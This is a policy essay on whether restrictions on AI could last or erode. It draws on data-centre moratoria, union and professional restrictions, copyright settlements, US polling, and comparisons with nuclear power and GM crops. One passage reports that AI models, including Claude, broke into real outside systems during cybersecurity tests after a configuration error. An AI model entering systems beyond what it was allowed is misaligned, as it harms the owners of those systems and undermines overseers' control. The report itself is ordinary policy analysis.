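The clearest evidence of organised resistance to AI is local opposition to data centres. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* describes a public tracker that listed 55 active local moratoria on data centres in April 2026 and 183 in August. By October, a separate count had passed 300. In *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, Collins (2026) found in June that opponents were succeeding in towns while state bills were struggling to pass.

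Some places have adopted moratoriums on data centres before any developer applied to build one there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 over concerns about water. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports both cases and counts seventeen ballot measures on data centres that had advanced during the year.

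Four states have tried to go further:

| State | What the restriction covered | Intended length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | One year from July 2026 | First statewide moratorium |
| Texas | Grid connections from August 2026, then environmental permits from September | Until state reviews were complete | Environmental permitting resumed in November |
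| Oregon | State land, then air and water-discharge permits from October 2026 | Until July 2027 | Widened once |
| Maine | Permits for data centres | Until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it |

Even the successful measures left a lot of room for building. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that covered data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order the next month set the threshold at 50 megawatts. It also directed officials to pause only incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Maine's governor rejected a moratorium because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

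Texas's pause was both the largest and the shortest. Governor Greg Abbott froze environmental permits for data centers on 21 September, six weeks before an election. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, described the order as the latest in a series of escalating efforts to slow development ahead of the vote. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found that regulators still took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

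Abbott lost the election anyway, and the state resumed permitting two weeks later (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The grid operator's audit of data centres was not due until December. The freeze appears to have eroded within two months, but it could return. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who challenged Abbott, had promised a moratorium until the legislature protected household electricity bills and ended tax breaks for data centres.

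### Can computing power move elsewhere?

So far, developers have mostly been able to build data centers despite local opposition. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that the bans would probably delay only three. Those projects account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, not counting the Texas freeze. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Many of the bans applied to the wrong site or to a permit the developer already had, and others would expire before the developer needed approval.

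The opposition looks much stronger in figures from Data Center Watch, which found that local opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). The two findings are compatible because SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria, while councils can also stop a project by refusing to rezone the land. Also, when a developer moves a blocked project to the next county, it still counts as blocked, even though the country loses no computing power.

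Opponents don't cause every delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputed a similar claim about the United States.

Developers will find it harder to move data centre projects elsewhere if whole states stop issuing permits. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. They looked at the main candidates for governor in ten important states and found that nine of the twenty wanted a pause on new building. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running,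 those states would contain about 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028. Texas accounts for about 18 gigawatts, close to 30 per cent of the national total, so the decisions of Hinojosa, a candidate for governor there, may matter more than all the county moratoria together.

Frontier training is especially easy to move, because the computers don't have to be near the model's users. A company that lost a site could also give training priority over its other work. Opponents of data centres would therefore have to restrict building across much of the country to slow frontier AI substantially. Even then, the restrictions would be motivated by water and electricity bills, so a developer who solved those problems would remove the reason for the restrictions without making its models any safer.

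### Drivers, dockworkers and licensed professions

Unions have mostly tried to restrict particular uses of AI. In California, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed a bill to require a trained human in every heavy driverless truck. The legislature passed versions of it in 2023 and 2024 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. New York's law on driverless vehicles was already restrictive, so unions there only had to stop it from being loosened. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, and transport unions objected. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

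Dockworkers on the American east coast had a stronger position because they could close the ports. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The contract they ratified in February 2025 also keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers introduce some new equipment only with guarantees about jobs. This is what Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts, since a fully automated port could keep working through the next strike.

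Licensed professions often have a restriction in place before AI arrives. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, planned to have a chatbot advise a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. He dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had warned him he could go to prison. No new law was needed, because practising law without a licence was already illegal.

Professions can also seek new laws. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, and the state's association of social workers supported the law. Therapists are still allowed to use AI for administrative work. The law may well protect patients from bad advice, but it also shuts out a cheaper competitor while letting therapists keep the savings from their own use of AI. Such a rule could remain after the safety reasons for it have gone,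 because the people who benefit from it are already organised.

### Writers and rights holders

Writers and publishers have so far won payment and control over how companies use AI more often than outright bans. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, but a writer may use AI if the studio agrees.

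Copyright owners have a different source of power, because a court can award them damages large enough to ruin a company. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not take Claude off the market, and it cost less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's valuation at the time.

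Record companies have made similar deals. Universal settled with the AI music service Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno, a rival service, a month later. Both agreements provided for licensed products. A record company that earns money from AI music has less reason to want it banned, although it still has good reason to want unlicensed competitors shut down.

Smaller companies may not survive long enough to settle. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence in 2020 for copying its material to build an AI research tool. Ross shut down early the next year, saying it could not afford the lawsuit. Four years later, a judge rejected Ross's main defence. Copyright claims can therefore remove a small company's product, but for the leading developers they have only been an expense and have not stopped frontier training.

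### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

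Public Citizen does not fit the economic theories very well, because its members don't stand to lose an unusual amount from AI. It is closer to a solution to Olson's problem, a permanent organisation that can act for millions of people who would never organise themselves. It may also win in court without persuading a legislature, since a single judge can order a company to stop.

The suit faces considerable legal obstacles. Since 2004, private groups suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property of their own. The state's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count resources it spent responding to the practice it is challenging, as long as the spending was not just for the lawsuit. But the companies would certainly appeal against an order to stop, and Congress could override state law. The suit could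 still give the companies a reason to accept safety conditions in a settlement. They would find it hard to end the suit just by paying the plaintiffs, who are asking for a change that money cannot replace.

### Can AI's winners pay its losers?

Bowman argues that governments should give residents who oppose building a share of the gains instead of trying to defeat them. He thinks this would also make reforms last, because a rule that residents dislike is easy for the next government to repeal. Data centre developers could afford to try it. The projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the second quarter were worth an average of $1.5 billion each. Paying $5,000 to each of 10,000 nearby households would cost $50 million, or about 3 per cent of such a project. The developer could pay before construction began, so residents would not have to trust a promise.

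Many politicians seem to want a bargain of this kind. In Barkin and colleagues' survey, the eleven candidates who did not want a pause all wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for the infrastructure they need. Some developers already offer credits on household electricity bills. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who met his standards, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The state House voted 134 to 68 to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act.

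Even in disputes over local building, developers cannot always pay opponents to give way. A town that is short of water may not want to sell it, and a town that adopts a moratorium before anyone has applied to build has no developer to bargain with. Data centres will also go first to the places most willing to accept money, so later developers will face more determined opponents.

Compensating workers would be harder. Nobody can list the people who will fail to get a job because of AI, whereas a developer can find the houses near a site on a map. Workers would also need payments for much longer, perhaps for the rest of their careers. A government could tax AI and pay everyone, but today's politicians cannot guarantee that their successors will keep doing so. Acemoglu and Robinson's problem is most severe here, because workers would have to give up the power to block AI before they knew whether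 the payments would continue.

### How large could the losing group become?

Nuclear power and GM crops threatened relatively few people's jobs. AI could threaten far more, which gives people who fear lock-in a good argument that restrictions could survive despite its economic value. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. About 70 million Americans work in management and professional jobs, so a similar rate among them would put about 13 million people out of work.

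The losses so far are much smaller and harder to attribute to AI. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also estimates that data centre construction has 319,000 more jobs than it would have if its earlier trend had continued. Those jobs help explain why building unions often support projects that residents oppose, and make it harder for unions to unite against AI.

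A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger gap, with 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the shortfall to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs. It named AI as a possible cause but did not establish how much of the gap AI explained.

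In Krusell and Ríos-Rull's theory, the young support new technology because they have no old skills to protect. If AI removes the junior jobs through which people acquire skills, the young could oppose it instead. But people who were never hired have no workplace in which to organise and no union to join, so a few thousand dockworkers at a port may have more power to block automation than a million graduates who cannot find office work. Even among private-sector workers in America, only about 6 per cent belong to a union.

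The graduates could have more influence as voters. Thirteen million votes would be about 8 per cent of the turnout in the 2024 presidential election, enough to decide most national contests if the graduates voted together. They might not, because some would blame trade or immigration for their trouble, and others would still use AI every day and want to keep it.

Even a large and angry group might not ask for a pause on frontier AI. An accountant who has lost her job to an existing model would gain little from one, because the pause would leave that model running. She might do better to campaign for a tax on AI, or for a law that reserves her work for licensed accountants. A pause would do more for a colleague who is still employed and whose job only the next model could do.

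## Public distrust and stigma

People with no job at risk and no data centre planned nearby may still distrust AI. If enough of them do, politicians could keep a restriction in force even though it makes most voters poorer. A restriction would be most likely to last if AI acquired a stigma, a public association with danger or wrongdoing that use and evidence do not easily remove. Nuclear power has such a stigma in many countries, and people who fear lock-in think AI could acquire one too.

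### Dread and blame

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic showed that people judge a danger by more than the number of deaths they expect from it. They worry most about hazards that seem uncontrollable, could cause a catastrophe and affect people who never chose the risk. They also worry about new and invisible hazards. The more people dread something, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

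Slovic compared how different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. But experts ranked X-rays seventh, and League members ranked them twenty-second. People dreaded radiation from a power station but accepted it from a doctor who was helping them.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. It has most of the features that Slovic's subjects dreaded, whereas a chatbot that helps with emails is familiar and easy to close. His findings suggest that people could fear superintelligence and like the chatbot, even if the same company makes both.

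People also notice harm more readily than missing benefits, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a company release a model that has a 95 per cent chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits and a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $1 trillion. On average, releasing it would be worth $45 billion. But if voters would credit her with only a tenth of the benefits and blame her for all of the harm, approving it would look to them like an expected loss of about $40 billion. She would have good reason to refuse, and to keep refusing after the danger had shrunk.

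People blame officials for blocking something when they know exactly what they are missing. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at US Food and Drug Administration headquarters because they could name the experimental drugs they wanted, and the agency soon gave patients earlier access. If AI development were paused, patients could not name the drugs they were missing.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

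Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in February in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* and YouGov (2026) found in May. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported a similar result from a September poll by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's research centre at the University of Chicago. McClain and Park (2026) asked about concern more generally in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules for AI, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies.

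| Dates in 2026 | Source and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Gottfried and colleagues, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| 9–11 May | YouGov, US adults | Is the pace of AI development too fast, too slow or about right? | 71% too fast, 2% too slow, 27% about right |
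| June | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| June | AI Policy Institute, same voters | A temporary ban, or no rules? | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
| 22–28 June | McClain and Park, 3,488 adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
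| 24–28 September | Labow, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |

In September, majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought AI was developing too quickly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. The argument about foreign rivals therefore seems less persuasive to the public than to policymakers in Washington.

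Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported this support about two weeks before the sponsors published the bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But only 21 per cent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a ban on more powerful systems to safety standards. Some voters may have supported banning superintelligence but not every more powerful model. Others probably wanted some protection and would have accepted less than a ban.

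CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A government that replaced a pause with safety tests might therefore please most voters, whether or not the tests worked.

### How much voters care

Few voters seem to choose a candidate because of AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found for Gallup in October that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. In April, Punchbowl News had asked senior congressional staff which three issues they thought would matter most to voters (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Of those staff, 93 per cent named inflation and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. They could have misjudged the voters, and they answered before most of the year's fights over data centres. But they advise the people who write the laws, so their guesses can affect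 legislation even when they are wrong.

A large majority can lose to a smaller group that cares more about the issue. Suppose 68 per cent of voters support a ban and 20 per cent oppose it. If one in twenty on each side would change their vote over the ban, a candidate who backs it gains 3.4 points and loses 1. If one in five opponents would change their vote, but still only one in twenty supporters, she gains 3.4 points and loses 4, so she is better off opposing the ban.

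In July, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's approach to AI, so either party could still win the public's confidence on the issue. If only one tries, opinion could split along party lines, and a restriction might last only until the other party won an election.

### Does using AI reduce distrust?

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026. If using AI made people trust it, support for restrictions should weaken as use spread.

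Heavy users of AI are somewhat less keen on regulation than other people. In a June and July poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63 per cent of heavy users said there was too little regulation, compared with 70 per cent of light users and 71 per cent of non-users. In March, YouGov (2026) found a wider gap on a different question. Among all Americans, 47 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62 per cent of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves.

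These comparisons cannot show that using AI changes anyone's mind. People who dislike AI are less likely to try it, which would produce the same gap. Heavy users may also be younger or have different jobs, and either could affect their opinions.

Trends over time offer little support for the idea that familiarity with AI brings trust. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, then hardly moved while chatbot use grew by half. Adults under 30 are especially heavy users of AI, but the share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Fear about work is one likely reason, since the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent over the same two years.

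But the flat national trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if heavy use caused the whole eight-point gap in the Annenberg poll, turning 16 per cent of adults from non-users into heavy users would lower the national figure by only 1.3 points, which a little bad news about jobs could easily offset. Researchers could learn more by following the same people before and after they start using AI, or by giving a random group free access.

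Public distrust of AI can fall as well as rise, and it still changes too quickly to be called a stigma. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good dropped from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

Many people use AI without trusting it much. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 27 per cent of Americans said they used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters such as hiring or parole without human supervision. Some may use it mainly to avoid falling behind. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42 per cent held both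 views.

Research on social media suggests that such people might welcome a limit that applied to everyone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their classmates stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. If AI is similar, surveys of what people would accept to give it up alone, like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, overstate how strongly users would resist a general restriction.

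### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

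Slovic argued that even an accident that does little damage can change opinion through what it seems to reveal. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it made many Americans doubt that anyone fully understood reactors. The AI incidents could have had a similar effect, because they suggested that companies did not fully control their models.

The polls show no jump in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. YouGov found 71 per cent in May and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September, though a difference between two pollsters is not good evidence of a fall. People may instead have come to see the danger as more serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in mid-September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks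 very serious. But in the same weeks, company leaders were calling for a slowdown and an election campaign was under way, so the incidents may not have caused the rise.

The effect on some politicians is easier to see. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence after "a string of AI-powered cyberattacks" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, 2026). President Trump dismissed calls for regulation on 14 September, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He signed an accord with AI companies at the end of the month, but its commitments were voluntary.

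### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

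The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders might reach further than its supporters expect. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But AI already matches skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work. If a court read the bill's definitions literally, they could cover products that people use every day, and those people would then stand to lose from the ban.

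The pause would end when the department finished its rules, not on a fixed date. The bill could therefore lead to lock-in if a president who liked the pause never finished the rules, or to erosion if one who disliked it quickly issued weak ones.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has poor prospects. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats' gains in November should help in the House, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Brendan Steinhauser's AI safety group praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds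 better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The bill is a harsh test of whether public distrust can lead to legislation, because most voters would choose a milder option if they had one. Mandatory safety standards would be a fairer test, since voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred them to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent. If Congress could not pass even those, it would suggest that distrust has little political influence.

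### Everyday products and frontier development

Cars are good evidence that people will tolerate a great deal of harm from something they use. Crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, but almost nobody proposes a ban, because most households own a car and would quickly feel the loss. People have kept using social media too. In a 2025 Pew survey, 48 per cent of American teenagers said it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 per cent said the same about its effect on them personally. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts that December, but still allowed adults to have them. If AI is like these products, distrust may lead to rules about safety and children, but most people may still be able to use it.

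Nuclear power is the best evidence that everyday use doesn't always protect a technology from restrictions. Reactors supplied electricity to millions of people who opposed them, and customers had little reason to feel grateful for reactors, because electricity from coal plants worked just as well. Everyday use protects a technology only if people credit that technology for the benefits they enjoy.

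Frontier development is more like a reactor than a car, because users see the chatbot but not the training run that will produce its successor. Many Americans already seem to separate chatbots from the development behind them. Half of adults use chatbots, but *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48 per cent of all Americans strongly opposed. Their reasons may be local, though, and have little to do with the models being trained.

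People also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar pattern in October 2025, when 48.6 per cent of adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society but 34.7 per cent saw it as that risky for the average American.

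This separation may not last. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Companies also sell their chatbots under the same names as their frontier models, so a disaster with an unreleased model could damage the reputation of both. Fear of radiation spread in a similar way. Hospitals shortened "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" to MRI partly because the word "nuclear" frightened patients, even though the scans have nothing to do with reactors. But patients kept having the scans under the new name, and an AI company could rename a chatbot just as easily.

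## Why some restrictions on valuable activities gave way and others held

Fear helped restrict nuclear power, but governments have also kept restrictions for decades on things that frighten people much less, such as new housing. Other restrictions collapsed within a few years of becoming expensive. Six features may help explain the difference: how much value is lost under the restriction, who would gain from lifting it, what substitutes people have, how much foreign rivals benefit, how strong opposition to the activity is, and how easily officials can enforce the rules.

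### Nuclear power

How much a country loses by not building reactors depends on what it uses instead. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimated what America would gain if better regulation let nuclear power replace a fifth of the country's electricity generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He assumed nuclear power would then cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal and about the same as gas.

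| Yearly gain | If nuclear power replaced coal | If nuclear power replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Less climate damage | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |

American regulators commonly value a prevented death at $10 million or more. At that value, the deaths avoided by replacing coal would be worth $200 billion a year, over four times as much as the other two gains together. But no power company could have charged for them, and hardly anyone who falls ill from coal smoke blames the shortage of reactors. So although society gave up a lot, the companies that could have built reactors may not have been very tempted. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the group's case studies, gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show much resistance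 to temptation.

Even the $16 billion is optimistic, because it depends partly on America matching South Korea's construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs. According to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by the Washington think tank IFP, some experts distrust the Korean figures because they come from the utility without an independent audit.

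In the United States, by contrast, nuclear plants begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much per kilowatt, after adjusting for inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 American plants and found that average costs more than doubled each time the industry doubled its total capacity. For three of the four main reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, rather than from the reactor's parts or the labour of installing them.

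Regulation explains much of the rise in the cost of building nuclear plants. IFP reports that the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators also applied new rules to plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. Some of the rules were sensible, since early designers had ignored earthquakes. IFP reads Eash-Gates and colleagues as showing that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988. Poor management and falling productivity could account for much of the rest.

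Demand for electricity also mattered. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, after which growth slowed sharply. Power companies cancelled coal plants as well as reactors, and because they no longer needed as many new plants, they had little reason to fight the rules that made plants expensive.

AI Impacts argues that restrictions also kept nuclear power expensive by depriving builders of practice. If so, the rules made nuclear power look less valuable, which made them easier to keep. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American construction costs rose even while builders were getting practice, which casts some doubt on AI Impacts' argument.

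Competing industries joined the opposition to nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. Chernobyl came too late to explain why American companies stopped launching new reactor projects in the 1970s, but it may help to explain why they did not resume. AI has no single rival industry, since companies in almost every field can use it.

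Countries with poor substitutes for nuclear power were often keener on reactors. France has little oil or gas of its own and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that the slowdown in nuclear investment after Chernobyl was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Italy is an exception because it also lacks fossil fuels but closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and 94 per cent of voters rejected new ones in 2011.

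Germany's closure of nuclear reactors shows how a policy that is expensive overall can look cheap to each voter. Heninger reports that closing half of the reactors added about $1.6 billion a year to the cost of producing electricity, which is less than $20 per German. He also cites an estimate that the closures caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefits of less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth $0.2 billion a year.

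### GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops gave European shoppers little reason to want the rules lifted. The first GM crops helped farmers, by surviving a weedkiller or producing their own insecticide, but the food looked and tasted the same. Any saving on maize or soya was a tiny part of the price of a packaged meal. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that EU farmers could earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they grew GM crops wherever the crops suited local conditions. Even the higher figure was less than 0.01 per cent of the EU's economic output.

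Genetically modified (GM) crops also reached Europe soon after a crisis over beef had made many people distrust official promises about food. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived that autumn.

Shoppers sometimes accepted GM food when they could see a benefit. From 1996, two British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Sales fell as the controversy grew, and the supermarkets withdrew it in 1999. The saving attracted customers but did not keep them, because they could switch back to ordinary purée for a few pence more.

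The EU's restrictions on GM crops have not kept them out of animal feed. The European Commission estimated in 2015 that the EU's livestock needed the equivalent of more than 36 million tonnes of soybeans a year, while its farmers grew about 1.4 million. Most of the rest came from North and South America, where nearly all soybeans are GM. Farmers could not have replaced these imports quickly or cheaply. Shoppers also hardly notice GM feed, because EU law requires labels on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

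In 2015, the EU gave national governments the power to ban the growing of GM crops, and most of them used it. The Commission proposed a similar power over imported GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected it that same year by 577 votes to 75. Feed companies and livestock farmers had warned of heavy costs, and many members of Parliament feared it would harm the single market. Europeans distrusted the technology in both cases, but restricted it only where doing so cost little. This is some of the best evidence for the erosion argument, although people who fear lock-in cite GM crops more often.

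Imports also reduced what Europe lost by not growing GM crops. Farmers in Brazil and the United States grew them, and European livestock farmers bought the cheaper feed. A country that paused AI development could similarly buy access to foreign models, unless its law banned those too.

### How far had these rules loosened by 2026?

American nuclear rules have loosened quickly since President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) described the NRC's 553-page July proposal as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In September the NRC proposed another broad overhaul of both licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

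The rules that the NRC had finished by mid-November are more modest. One lets companies support their applications with test results from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another aims to settle most contested hearings in about a year, instead of the several years they often took (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). A third narrows the work of an independent safety committee to new designs and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Under the first two rules, applicants still have to meet the same safety standards, so the NRC's changes so far have mostly made licensing faster.

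AI contributed to this but did not start it. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to work faster. Members of both parties supported the act for reasons that included climate change and competition with Russia and China. Trump's order mentions AI as an industry that reactors could power, and technology companies have become large customers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner planned to restart.

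Loosening the rules may not be enough to get many reactors built. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* concludes that, at recent American and western European construction costs, new reactors could not compete even if fossil-fuel plants had to pay for their pollution. Data centre developers in a hurry can buy gas turbines instead.

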